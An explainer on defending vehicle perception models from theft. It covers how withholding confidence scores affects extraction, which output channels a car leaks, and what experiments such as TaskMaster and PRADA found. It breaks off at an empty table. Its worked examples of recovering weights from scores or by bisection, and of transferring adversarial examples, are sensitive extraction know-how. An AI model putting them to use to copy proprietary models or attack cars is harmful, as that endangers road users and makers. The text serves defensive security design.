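# Limiting Model Theft from Deployed Vehicles: What Withholding Outputs Achieves and What Physical Access Still Permits

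## What model theft is, and how a vehicle differs from an online service

Model extraction means obtaining a working copy of a machine-learning model, or its internal values, without the owner's permission. Most research on it concerns online services, where a customer sends an image or text to the provider's computer, gets a prediction back, and tries to rebuild the model from many such exchanges. A carmaker has a different problem because it sells the customer the computer that runs the model.

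In traffic-sign recognition, for example, a camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network identifies the signs, and the dashboard shows a symbol. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed the websites and manuals of the fifteen best-selling car brands in the United States and found evidence of such cameras in at least thirteen. The software is closed-source. If the manufacturer also withholds the system's confidence scores, copying the model by querying it becomes harder, but anyone who buys the car still gets a copy of the model inside it.

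### From a camera image to a sign symbol

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds some constants (the biases) and passes the results through a fixed function. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, write one layer as

f(a) = g(Aa + B)

where a is the incoming list, A holds the weights, B holds the biases and g is the fixed function. A common choice for g is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero and leaves the others alone. Networks for camera images often use convolutional layers, which slide one small set of weights (a window of 3 by 3 pixels, say) across the whole picture, so that the same edge detector works in every corner of it.

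A network's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. Its weights, including biases, are the numbers the network learns by training on labelled images. For example, a layer that joins 100 inputs to 3 outputs has 303 weights, one for each of the 300 connections and a bias for each output. The architecture determines how many weights there are and where each one goes, but not their values. A thief who has only the architecture therefore still has to train the network, while one who has only the weights doesn't know how to arrange them.

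A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Take one with three: stop sign, yield sign, and 25 mph speed limit. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number. The softmax formula then turns the three logits z₁, z₂ and z₃ into confidence scores, which are positive and add up to 100%:

confidence in class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

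The hard label is simply the class with the highest score. With invented but typical numbers, three photographs of stop signs might come out like this:

| Photograph | Logits (stop, yield, 25 mph) | Confidence scores (stop, yield, 25 mph) | Hard label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean stop sign | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | Stop |
| Dirty stop sign | 1.2, 1.1, 0.9 | 37.8%, 34.2%, 28.0% | Stop |
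| Stop sign half under snow | 0.9, 1.1, 0.4 | 35.4%, 43.2%, 21.4% | Yield (wrong) |

Each step from left to right discards information. Softmax discards only the logits' common offset, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same scores as 4, 2 and 1. The gaps between logits can still be recovered from the scores. For the clean sign, the natural logarithm of 84.4/11.4 is 2.0, which is the gap between the "stop" and "yield" logits. The hard label discards nearly everything. An observer who sees only the symbol cannot tell the clean sign from the dirty one, even though the model nearly gave a different answer for the dirty one. Such near-ties are valuable to someone copying the model because they show where its answer changes. A maker can also choose an output in between, such as the winning class with its score.

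A real perception system outputs more than a class. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey by Gupta and Passerone (2026), lists object labels, locations, velocities, trajectories and confidence scores among the outputs that need protection. These go to the software that plans the car's movements, and the driver sees at most a small part of them. Withholding scores therefore means keeping them off the screen and off any connector that an outsider can read. The chip still has to compute the logits to find the largest, so they exist briefly inside the car on every frame.

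### What a thief may want

Jagielski and colleagues sort extraction attacks by how closely the copy is meant to resemble the original. The least demanding aim is task accuracy, the probability that the copy gives the correct answer on inputs typical of the task. Fidelity is the probability that the copy gives the same answer as the original, even when the original is wrong. For the snow-covered stop sign that the original misreads as "yield", a copy built for task accuracy should answer "stop", while a copy built for fidelity should answer "yield".

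A copy can match the original's task accuracy and still give different answers on some inputs. Suppose each model reads 950 of 1,000 sign photographs correctly, so both have a task accuracy of 95%. If each model's 50 mistakes fall on different photographs, the two give the same answer on only 900, and fidelity is 90%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, fidelity is 100%. Fidelity also depends on what counts as the same answer. Jagielski and colleagues compare only hard labels, while *RADEP* (2025), a paper on a defence against extraction, defines fidelity more loosely as agreement between the two models' outputs on identical inputs.

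Functional equivalence is the extreme case of fidelity, in which the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, including images that would never occur on a road. Because computers round numbers, researchers usually allow some difference. In *Navigating the Deep* (2025), a copy qualifies if its output differs from the original's by no more than a fraction ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the copy's output must be within 1% of the original's on at least 99.9% of inputs.

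Even a functionally equivalent copy need not contain the same weights because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, many different ReLU networks behave identically. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, 3x + 1), which the next layer multiplies by 4. For x = 2, it contributes 28. Doubling the neuron's weight and bias and halving the multiplier gives max(0, 6x + 2) multiplied by 2, which is also 28 for x = 2 and matches the original for every other x. Swapping the order of neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output either. Querying a model can therefore at best narrow the original down to a family of equivalent networks, whereas copying the stored file gives the thief the original weights and achieves all three aims at once.

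*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. A thief in this narrow sense wants to benefit from the model without paying for it, and needs only a copy that performs the task accurately. With an online service, the motive is often to avoid paying for each query. Car owners don't pay per query, so a stolen sign recogniser is more likely to appeal to a competitor or supplier who wants to skip the development work, which is expensive. Jagielski and colleagues note that searching for a good architecture and training method often costs more than training the final model, and collecting the data adds to the cost.

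Reconnaissance means studying the copy to attack the original, for instance by designing a sticker that makes the car overlook a stop sign. With a copy, the attacker can calculate how each change to the image shifts the scores, try thousands of designs in private and print the best one. Fidelity matters because designs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the car too. Without a copy, the attacker has to develop the sticker on a publicly available model and hope that it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues assume this situation for commercial cars, and know of no effective general way to reverse-engineer those systems. An attacker may also use a faithful copy to violate privacy, by working out whether a particular photograph was in the training data.

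Gupta and Passerone observe that attacks on a model tend to be hard to carry out at first, but that the attacker can reuse an extracted model across many vehicles. If a maker installs the same network in a whole range of cars, an attacker needs to buy only one to work on.

### Three levels of access

Researchers disagree about which attacks count as model extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Distributed Computing Environments*, define it as an attack that uses query access to a model's predictions. Gupta and Passerone also include reverse engineering and unauthorized access to the model's files. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of attacks on the chips that run neural networks, likewise includes both recovering the architecture and parameters and building an approximate replica from outputs. The broader definition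 is the right one for a vehicle, because under the narrow one a maker could declare the model safe from extraction while its file sits unencrypted in the car.

What a person can obtain from a vehicle depends on their access, which can be divided into three levels. The lowest is watching the vehicle behave. A passenger can see the dashboard and a bystander can see whether the car brakes, but this reveals little about the network itself. In the cars that Wang and colleagues examined, the display showed a new speed limit only as the car passed the sign, not when the system detected it. By then the network had processed a series of frames, and the observer saw only one delayed symbol for all of them.

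At the next level of access, a person can feed the model inputs and read its outputs. Each input and its observed output make one query, and a person who collects enough queries can train a substitute model on them. According to *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an attacker at this level needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. Every customer of an online service already uses the model this way. A car's owner has to do more work, such as holding printed signs in front of the camera or replacing the camera's signal with image files, and recording the response each time. How much the owner learns from each query depends heavily on what the response contains. For the dirty stop sign above, the response could be the single word "stop" or three numbers that show how close the decision was.

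The highest level of access is physical possession of the hardware. A car's owner can open the housing of its computer, reach the memory chips and attach instruments, with nobody watching and no deadline. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting attack surface as twofold. A model on a device has the algorithmic weaknesses of any model that accepts inputs and returns outputs, as well as physical weaknesses that come from the particular chip and program running it. Side channels such as power use and electromagnetic emission carry information about the computation, and fault injection can disturb it. Attacks at this level also include reading the model directly from storage.

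Joud and colleagues also distinguish the abstract model from its implementation on a given device. A maker may round the weights to fit a small chip, so that the network in the car no longer behaves exactly like the one in the laboratory. This rounding hardly protects against reconnaissance, since the rounded version is the one used on the road and the one the car's owner has access to.

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey of heat-related attacks on autonomous vehicles, Aaryan and Zhou (2026) distinguish a physical attacker from a program that only runs on the same chip as the perception model, such as an entertainment app. Even without administrator rights, such a program may be able to read the chip's temperature, power use or clock frequency and infer something about the model from them. Whether it can do so in a given car depends on how tightly the maker restricts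 access to those readings. Although this is a borderline case, it belongs with hardware access because the program observes the chip at work and does not need the model's outputs.

### Who controls the machine

An online provider keeps the computer that runs the model and gives customers access through an interface. According to *Caliber* (2026), a paper on protecting services that return scores, the provider sees every query along with the account, network address and time. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the defences this arrangement allows: requiring users to identify themselves, logging and analysing their queries, limiting the query rate, altering or shortening outputs, and revising these measures when a new attack appears.

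These controls are far from perfect because, as *Caliber* acknowledges, a provider cannot reliably tell extraction from heavy but legitimate use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that each query looks plausible by itself and the suspicious signal builds up only over many queries. But the provider still has a record of the queries, and it can slow a customer down or close the account.

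A carmaker gives up most of this when it sells the car. It can program the car to count and report what the network processes, but the owner decides whether the car has a connection, and a computer removed to a workbench may never have one. It is also unclear what a counter should look for. A network that handles 30 frames a second answers 108,000 queries in an hour of ordinary driving, so any limit high enough for a commute also allows a thief many queries. A thief would not choose ordinary road scenes, and software in the car might notice a long run of printed test cards, but the suspect would own the hardware running that software.

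A carmaker also has no clean equivalent to closing an account. It can stop sending updates or end the car's online services, but the network will keep recognising signs with the weights it has. A remote command could switch the network off if the car received it, but this would take a safety function away from a driver who may have done nothing wrong. An online provider can also replace a weak defence overnight, whereas a car keeps its chips for as long as it stays on the road, and a software update cannot fix every weakness in them.

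Zhao and colleagues, who name autonomous vehicles among the devices that run models locally, express the difference in notation. An attacker on an online service collects pairs (x, M(x)), where x is the input and M(x) is the model's output. An attacker with the device collects triples (x, M(x), S(x)), where S(x) is a side-channel measurement from the same run. Withholding scores reduces M(x) to a hard label or less, which hinders only attackers whose access is limited to watching the car or querying it. It does not make S(x) less informative, and a thief who can read the stored model from the car's memory needs no queries.

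## List everything the vehicle reveals

A carmaker that hides confidence scores from the driver may still expose them elsewhere. The camera unit may send them to another computer, or the vehicle may write them to a log file or upload them to the maker's servers with a batch of difficult images. A designer needs to list every place the outputs appear before choosing which ones to withhold.

The list should start from individual models, because a single entry for "the AI" would hide differences in what they output and who can read it. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, written in 2021 by Dede, Naydenov and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a car's AI software as a combination of many components that use different methods and sensors. A sign recogniser, a pedestrian detector and the software that works out the car's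 position have different outputs, and different people can read them.

### Six channels to check

For each model, the designer traces every output from the chip that computes it to the part of the car that uses, stores or discards it. The designer also traces the inputs, because an output is much less useful to a thief who can't tell which image produced it. The list records what each channel carries, its precision and timing, who can read it, and whether the maker can close it. Precision and timing matter because a score rounded to the nearest 10% reveals less than one with six decimals, and a daily summary reveals less than a time-stamped value for each frame.

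For a typical car, the first draft might look like this:

| Channel | What it may carry | Who can read it | Can the maker close it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving behaviour | Steering, braking and speed, which depend on several models at once | Anyone nearby | No |
| Driver's display | Sign symbols, warnings, drawings of nearby traffic | Anyone in the car | Partly: the symbol has to stay, but a score does not |
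| Diagnostic port | Fault codes, sensor readings, sometimes live values from a module | The owner, workshops, anyone with the right tool | Partly: repairers need some access |
| Logs and crash recorders | Speed, braking, system status, possibly detected objects and scores | The owner, investigators, the maker | Partly: the law requires some records |
| Uploads to the maker | Images, labels, scores, fault reports | The maker and its contractors | Largely, by sending less and encrypting it |
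| Messages between internal modules | Lists of objects with positions and class probabilities | An owner who attaches an instrument to the wiring | Partly: encryption makes reading them harder |

The table leaves out side channels such as power use, which require measurements on the running chip.

Some of these channels reveal more than they appear to. Driving behaviour, for example, can reveal the model's confidence as well as a hard label, such as whether the car brakes for a sign. Suppose the planning software starts to slow the car gently when the probability of a stop sign passes 30% and brakes harder as the probability rises. An observer could then roughly estimate the score from the deceleration, even though the maker never displays a number. Traffic, road gradient and the driver's use of the pedals will make that estimate less accurate, so the designer should test how well it works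 on a real road.

Encrypted uploads can have a similar weakness. Many training schemes favour images the model was unsure about, so a maker might program the car to upload any frame whose winning score is below 50%. In the earlier example, the car would upload the dirty stop sign (37.8%) but not the clean one (84.4%). An owner could hold test cards in front of the camera and watch the car's data connection. They couldn't read the encrypted images, but a burst of traffic would reveal a near-tie. Sending the frames later in fixed-size batches would remove most of that signal.

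A list drawn from design documents may miss some outputs. Engineers use extra messages and detailed logs during development, and some may remain switched on in customers' cars. Someone should therefore connect to a production vehicle, record what comes out of each port and cable, and compare it with the list.

### Why hidden scores still travel inside the car

Cars with automated driving functions usually combine several sensors, a process called sensor fusion. They do so because sensors with different abilities supply both complementary and redundant information, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2026), the general part of an international standard for messages between sensors and the fusion unit. For instance, a camera captures colour and shape well, while a radar measures speed directly.

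When the sensors disagree, the fusion unit needs to know how sure each of them is. Suppose that an object must be either a pedestrian or a cyclist, that both are equally common, and that the sensors make their mistakes independently. The camera gives 70% for pedestrian and 30% for cyclist, while the radar gives 40% and 60%. Multiplying the figures for each class yields

pedestrian : cyclist = 0.70 × 0.40 : 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.28 : 0.18

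or a 61% probability of a pedestrian. Had the camera given 95% and 5%, the same calculation would yield 93%. With hard labels, the fusion unit would receive "pedestrian" from the camera and "cyclist" from the radar in both cases, and it couldn't tell the weak disagreement from the strong one. Planning software has a similar need. A 20% chance of a pedestrian ahead may justify slowing down even if "plastic bag" is the likelier class.

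The ISO standard includes such numbers in its message format. ISO published the part on detected objects in June 2026. The final draft of that part, which went to a vote in February 2026, requires an existence probability for every potentially moving object, such as a car or pedestrian. This is the probability that the object is there at all. The draft also requires a confidence value for each class that the sensor lists for the object. The standard binds only makers that adopt it, and it specifies the content of the messages but not their electrical form, so whether the scores cross an exposed cable or stay within a single chip might vary between cars.

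Open-source driving software follows the same pattern. ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a framework that lets programs in a robot or vehicle exchange messages. ROS's *ObjectClassification* defines a message with two fields, a label chosen from twelve (car, pedestrian, animal and so on) and a probability from 0.0 to 1.0. ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs*, the message package for the open driving system Autoware, also includes a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0 for each traffic-light element. Commercial sensors can reveal more. For a Continental radar, ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object* lists an existence probability and separate values from 0 to 100 for eight classes, so anyone reading these messages sees the values for the less likely classes as well as the most likely one.

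The most complete format of this kind comes from simulation. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::DetectedMovingObject::CandidateMovingObject Struct Reference* defines a probability for each candidate type of a detected object, and these must sum to one. The probabilities assume that the object exists, so an existence probability of 90% and a pedestrian probability of 70% together mean a 63% chance of a real pedestrian. The candidate list is equivalent to a softmax layer's full set of confidence scores. A team that develops against such an interface has a reason to keep the same fields in the vehicle's production software.

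Gupta and Passerone count the interfaces to planning and control as part of the vision system, and it makes sense for the inventory to include them too. The maker can shorten the path between recognition and fusion by running both on one chip, or encrypt the messages that have to cross a cable. It can also drop fields that no receiving program uses. Deleting the probabilities altogether would make copying harder, but the software that drives the car would work less well.

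### TaskMaster: recovering a secret filter by watching it work

An attacker can learn a model's internal values by observing its inputs and outputs, without sending it any chosen queries. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Play the Imitation Game* for localisation, the task of working out where the car is. Their attack, TaskMaster, targets an error-state Kalman filter, a set of equations that combines data from satellite positioning, a laser scanner (LiDAR) and motion sensors. The filter isn't a neural network, and its equations are in textbooks. The secret is the parameters that determine how much weight it gives each sensor.

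These parameters are hard to find. A developer of the filter in Apollo, Baidu's driving system, told Zhang and colleagues that a specialised team needed more than six months to tune it. Baidu has released much of Apollo's source code but keeps this module closed. The filter's published error is 5.4 centimetres, compared with 1.17 and 1.91 metres for two academic versions. Zhang and colleagues spent five weeks trying to extract the parameters from Apollo's program file, and failed.

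A one-dimensional version shows why the filter's behaviour gives the parameters away. The filter first predicts the car's position from its last position and its motion, then corrects the prediction with a sensor reading:

K = P / (P + R)

new position = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

P is the variance of the prediction, a measure of how uncertain it is, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. Take a prediction of 100 metres and a satellite reading of 101 metres. If P is 0.04 and R is 0.36, K equals 0.1 and the filter moves its estimate to 100.1 metres. If R is only 0.04, K rises to 0.5, which gives the sensor more weight, and the estimate becomes 100.5 metres. An observer who sees the prediction, the reading and the result can calculate K, and can also calculate R if they know P. In a real car, P is hidden and changes with every step, but it follows known equations, so a long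 enough series of inputs and outputs narrows down the parameters behind it.

Zhang and colleagues consider three attackers, all of whom know the structure of the filter. The first buys, rents or borrows the car and attaches instruments to the wiring between its computers to read the filter's inputs and outputs. The second plugs a device into a USB port to read unencrypted sensor data, or brings separate sensors. This attacker can't see the filter's output, only the steering, throttle and braking commands the car computes from it. The third follows in another car and estimates everything from outside.

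The attack trains a substitute filter. It starts with guessed parameters, runs the substitute on the recorded sensor data and measures how far its output differs from the target's. Because the filter's equations are differentiable, the attacker can calculate which small change to each parameter would reduce the difference, make that change and repeat. Zhang and colleagues use knowledge of the physics to reduce the number of unknowns from 225 to four in one matrix, and from 27 to nine across three smaller matrices. The attack alternates between these two groups, adjusting one while holding the other fixed.

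When the filter's output is hidden, the attacker adds a simulated controller behind the substitute filter and compares driving commands instead. This controller doesn't have to be the one in the target car. Apollo steers with a method that doesn't suit this kind of optimisation, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one.

For training they used 1,000 consecutive data points, or about 25 seconds of driving. They tested the substitute on other trips by measuring the difference between its estimates and those of the original, so the results describe fidelity:

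| Attacker | Difference from a filter the researchers built | Difference from Baidu Apollo's filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads internal messages | 2.9–8.9 cm | 37–118 cm |
| Reads sensor data and driving commands | 1.3–3.6 cm | 62–126 cm |
| Follows the car | 0.58–5.67 m | 1.26–3.07 m |

Zhang and colleagues got the centimetre-level result with a filter they had built themselves from a published description. They knew its true parameters, and the values recovered by the attacker who reads internal messages were off by only a little over 1%. The copy of Apollo's filter, however, differed from the original by at least 37 centimetres, about seven times the original's own published error, so it lost most of the advantage that made the filter worth stealing. They suspect that Apollo's filter contains extra steps that their substitute lacked. They still consider the extracted parameters a useful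 starting point for a competitor's own tuning, which seems plausible, although they didn't test the copy in a moving car.

The tests also assumed access to the vehicle's signals. Zhang and colleagues did not tap the wiring of a production car, but fed recordings from a Korean mapping vehicle into the two filters on a computer. They used 5 of the 31 available recordings because the filters did not work reliably on the others. 25 seconds was enough partly because the attack had only 13 unknowns to find. A sign recogniser can have millions of weights, and this experiment gives no reason to think that half a minute of driving would reveal them.

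Hiding the filter's output did not protect the filter that the researchers had built. Of the first two attackers, the one who saw only driving commands obtained a slightly closer copy than the one who saw the filter's output. With Apollo's filter, hiding the output helped a little at best. A maker can't assume that an internal value is safe just because it goes straight to another module, if that module's output depends on the value and an outsider can read both that output and the first module's input.

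Detecting suspicious queries would not help here, because the attacker only watches ordinary driving. Zhang and colleagues suggest encrypting all internal messages and making the car's computers erase the parameters when they detect tampering. Neither measure stops an attacker who follows in another car, but that attacker also produced the least accurate copies.

### The Bosch case studies

*Emerging AI Security Threats for Autonomous Cars* (Lekkala, Motwani and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on neural networks for driving. The short paper is by four Bosch employees who were developing AIShield, a commercial product that protects models against extraction, so they had an interest in showing that the threat is serious. They queried the models directly with synthetic images rather than through a car's camera, display or wiring. Their results therefore show what an attacker might achieve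 after gaining clean access to a model's input and output.

The first target was a pedestrian detector, which draws a box around each person. The usual measure of its quality is the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same size, each 100 pixels wide, are offset sideways by 10 pixels, the overlap is 90/110, or 82%. The Bosch copy, trained without any real images, reached 85.7%, against 96.1% for the original.

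Lekkala and colleagues then used the copy to plan an attack on the original. They calculated small changes to an image that would mislead the copy, then gave the altered image to the original. A noise level of 7% was enough to fool it, compared with 5% when they had full access to the original. The copy was noticeably worse at finding pedestrians but nearly as useful for designing an attack, so a copy's lower accuracy doesn't mean the original is safe.

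The second target recognised 43 classes of German traffic sign with 97% accuracy. Lekkala and colleagues first queried it with random square blobs and trained a copy on the answers. The copy's top-5 accuracy, which is how often the correct sign was among its five highest-scoring classes, was 91.69%. When they added noisy versions of 3% of the images in the original dataset, it rose to 94.47%. This second test assumes that the attacker knows something about the training data, which is realistic for signs because anyone can photograph them.

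Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure for this task. Choosing five classes at random would succeed in 12% of cases, and a copy that ranks a 50 km/h limit above the true limit of 30 still counts as correct, even though a dashboard can show only one answer. Top-5 accuracy also measures task accuracy and is a poor guide to fidelity. Lekkala and colleagues don't report how many queries they made or whether the targets returned scores or only labels. Their results therefore confirm that direct access is dangerous but don't show how much hiding the scores would help a maker.

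### What a maker has to disclose

The law or road safety requires some channels to stay open. EU rules have required an event data recorder in every new car since July 2024. It stores a few seconds of data around a crash, including speed, braking and the activation of safety systems, which authorities can use for accident research. US federal rules don't require a recorder, but they specify what a fitted one must store and require a tool for reading it to be commercially available. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator adopted a rule that lengthens the record before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raises the sampling rate from two to ten samples per second. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes the data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. A maker in the US therefore has to assume that someone trying to steal the model can lawfully read the recorder of a car they own.

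UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires a second record, the data storage system for automated driving. It logs when the driving system was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. The log is meant to establish whether the driver or the system was in control. A maker can comply with the requirements for both this log and the event data recorder without storing class probabilities. UN bodies have been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving, so the designer should check which rules apply when the car goes for approval.

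The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, goes further by giving users of connected products, including cars, a right to the data their use generates. The right covers raw and pre-processed data, such as sensor readings, and the information needed to interpret them. Under the Act's original timetable, products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must also be designed to give users direct access to this data, where relevant and technically feasible.

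The Act's recitals exclude information that a maker derives from the data through substantial additional investment, for instance by using complex proprietary algorithms. The confidence scores of a sign recogniser seem to fit that description, although a court may eventually have to decide what the exclusion covers. Another recital excludes data that the product is designed not to store or transmit outside the component that generates it. The inventory therefore matters legally, because a score that stays inside the camera unit is easier to withhold than one that the car sends to a central computer and logs.

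The Act also lets the maker require confidentiality measures before it shares trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse to share them if serious economic damage is highly likely. It bars users from using the data to develop a competing connected product. That ban gives the maker grounds to sue a competitor, but it won't stop anyone willing to break the law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments that would widen the trade-secret exception, so a maker should check the current text before it finalizes the design.

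There is also a good case for recording more than the law requires. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, US investigators used the car's logs to reconstruct what its software perceived. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an "other" object, and it discarded her earlier path each time. A recorder limited to speed and braking would have shown that the car failed to stop, but not why. Outside researchers also need some access to test a maker's safety claims, and owners have a reasonable interest in knowing how their car reached a decision.

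The argument for secrecy is that it protects the investment in the model and makes reconnaissance harder. Detailed logs that help an investigator understand one failure could help an attacker produce more, and the Bosch results suggest that even an imperfect copy of the model would be enough for that. But these are stronger reasons to restrict access to the scores than to avoid recording them. A car can encrypt its detailed log with a public key while the maker or an independent body holds the private key, so someone who opens the computer won't find a key for reading old entries. The scores are still briefly unencrypted before the car writes them to the log. The maker also has to decide in advance who may unlock the log after a crash, because an investigator shouldn't have to depend on the goodwill of the company under investigation.

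## Decide how much each output says

Once a maker has listed its channels, it can choose how much detail each one gives. A thief usually needs more queries to copy the model when each answer contains less, but how many more depends heavily on the model and on the images the thief has.

### From logits to a hard label

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output. The table applies them to the clean stop sign from the earlier example, whose logits were 4, 2 and 1.

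| Level | Output for the clean stop sign | Content with 43 classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 | 43 numbers |
| All scores | 84.4%, 11.4%, 4.2% | 43 numbers that add up to 100% |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | Stop 84.4%, yield 11.4% | The k likeliest classes and their scores |
| Top score | Stop 84.4% | One class and one score |
| Hard label | Stop | One class |

How much each reduction in output hides depends on the number of classes. With three classes, returning only the top two scores hides nothing. The scores sum to 100%, so if the top two are 84.4% and 11.4%, the third must be 4.2%. With two classes, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", the top score alone reveals the other. With 43 classes, the top score does not reveal how the remainder is divided among the other 42, and a hard label carries at most 5.4 bits of information, the base-2 logarithm of 43.

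Shortening a long list of scores may do little to prevent copying. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 queries to copy an image classifier with 1,000 classes, which its owner had trained on a billion Instagram images. They measured how often the correct class was among the copy's five highest-scoring ones. The figure was 84.8% for a copy trained on all 1,000 scores and 85.0% for one trained on only the top five. Training on public labels, without any queries, gave 83.5%. Querying the model therefore helped only slightly in this test, whether the copy learned from five scores or 1,000.

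Some interfaces reveal more than logits. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) lists attacks on models that return explanations of their predictions or return gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly. Developers use both for debugging, but a production car doesn't need to expose either.

### What three scores give away

A small model shows why scores are so valuable. Suppose it decides whether a red object is a stop sign from two measurements, x₁ and x₂, using weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5. This is logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network with a single layer:

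logit = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5

score for "stop" = 1 / (1 + exp(−logit))

A thief who knows this form but not its three numbers makes three queries. For each score p, the thief can undo the last step by calculating the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Score for "stop" | Logit | Hard label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | Stop |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | Stop |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | Not stop |

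At (0, 0) the logit equals the bias, which is 0.5. Moving to (1, 0) raises the logit by 2, so the first weight is 2, and moving to (0, 1) lowers it by 1, so the second weight is −1. With unrounded scores, the thief recovers the model exactly. Even the three-decimal scores in the table give weights of 2.000 and −0.996 and a bias of 0.498.

Infinitely many models fit the hard labels for the same queries. For example, a model with weights of 1 and −2 and a bias of 1 also gives "stop", "stop" and "not stop", but it labels (1, 2) differently from the original.

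A thief with hard labels can instead search for the boundary between the two answers. The point (1, 0) gives "stop" and (0, 1) gives "not stop", so the answer must change somewhere on the line between them. The midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), gives "stop", which means the change lies in the half nearer to (0, 1). Ten such halvings, a method called bisection, narrow the location down to about a thousandth of the line, near (0.167, 0.833). A second search, between (0, 0) and (0, 1), ends at (0, 0.5). The boundary through these two points is

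x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5

which is where the original's logit equals zero. The thief now has a copy that gives the right label almost everywhere, at a cost of about 20 queries instead of three.

The thief can recover the weights and bias only up to a positive scale factor. Multiplying them all by ten doesn't move the boundary, but it raises the score at (0, 0) from 62.2% to 99.3%, and the thief can't tell which of these models is in the car. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the car's answers, but it prevents them from learning how close each decision was.

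### How many more queries hard labels require

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used the same algebra on real services. Their attack needs one more scored answer than the model has inputs, and it recovered two-class logistic models with 41 queries on average. They also trained a model on Amazon's service to recognise handwritten digits, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy gave the same answer as the original on every test input.

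Withholding the scores increased the number of queries needed to copy a model. Searching for the boundary of the two-class models took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with scores. For logistic models with more classes, the number rose from 260 to 26,000. For small neural networks, it rose from 5,410 to 108,200, while agreement fell from over 99.9% to 99.2%.

These results are an outdated guide to modern perception. The largest of these neural networks had 2,225 weights, and nobody could solve a camera network's equations in the same way. Later attacks instead train a substitute model on the target's answers to imitate it.

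Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Knockoff Nets*, showed that such a thief needs neither the target model's training data nor knowledge of its architecture. They sent the target random photographs from other collections, recorded its scores and trained a different network to reproduce them. A reasonable copy of one commercial image-analysis service cost about $30. Researchers still use the method as a benchmark. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) tests with Knockoff Nets and a second attack that also learns from returned scores.

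*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) re-examined the attack and pointed out two assumptions that favour the thief: the service returns the complete list of scores, and the thief starts from a network already trained on a large public image collection. The attack did much worse without scores. The target model, which sorts small images into ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats, had 94.6% accuracy. According to figures that Oliynyk and colleagues compiled, 100,000 queries with unrelated photographs produced a copy with 88.2% accuracy when the service returned scores, but only 53.6% when it returned just labels.

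In a test on traffic signs, by contrast, scores improved the copy's agreement with the target by only 0 to 3 percentage points. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, attacked a recogniser with 43 classes and 95% accuracy, using up to 50 real sign images per class, or 2,150 queries in total. The copy agreed with the target on about 47% of test images.

Scores were more useful for planning attacks on the original. Juuti and colleagues altered images until they misled the copy, then checked whether these adversarial examples also misled the original. When the attack required one particular wrong answer, 35% of these examples succeeded with a copy trained on scores and 25% with one trained on labels. When any wrong answer would do, at least 91% succeeded with labels alone, and scores added no more than 4 percentage points. The alterations were large, up to a quarter of each pixel's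 full brightness range, so these rates don't apply to a discreet sticker. Still, hiding scores would do little to protect this recogniser from an attacker who will accept any wrong answer.

In another experiment, Juuti and colleagues copied a model using only its labels and 110,800 queries, most of them for synthetic images. Randomly changing the colours of sign photographs produced the copy that agreed most with the target, at 64%, but only about 10% of the targeted adversarial examples made with that copy worked. Moving images towards randomly chosen wrong classes gave only 51% agreement, yet 76% of the targeted examples worked. A maker worried about reconnaissance should therefore measure both how often a copy agrees with the target and how well attacks transfer from it.

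The most thorough recent evidence on labels comes from Oliynyk and colleagues, who trained 180 copies of each of three classifiers without using scores. The table gives the accuracy of copies of one of these classifiers, which was itself 93.6% accurate. These copies started from a pre-trained network.

| Queries | Target's own training images | Similar images from another collection | AI-generated images |
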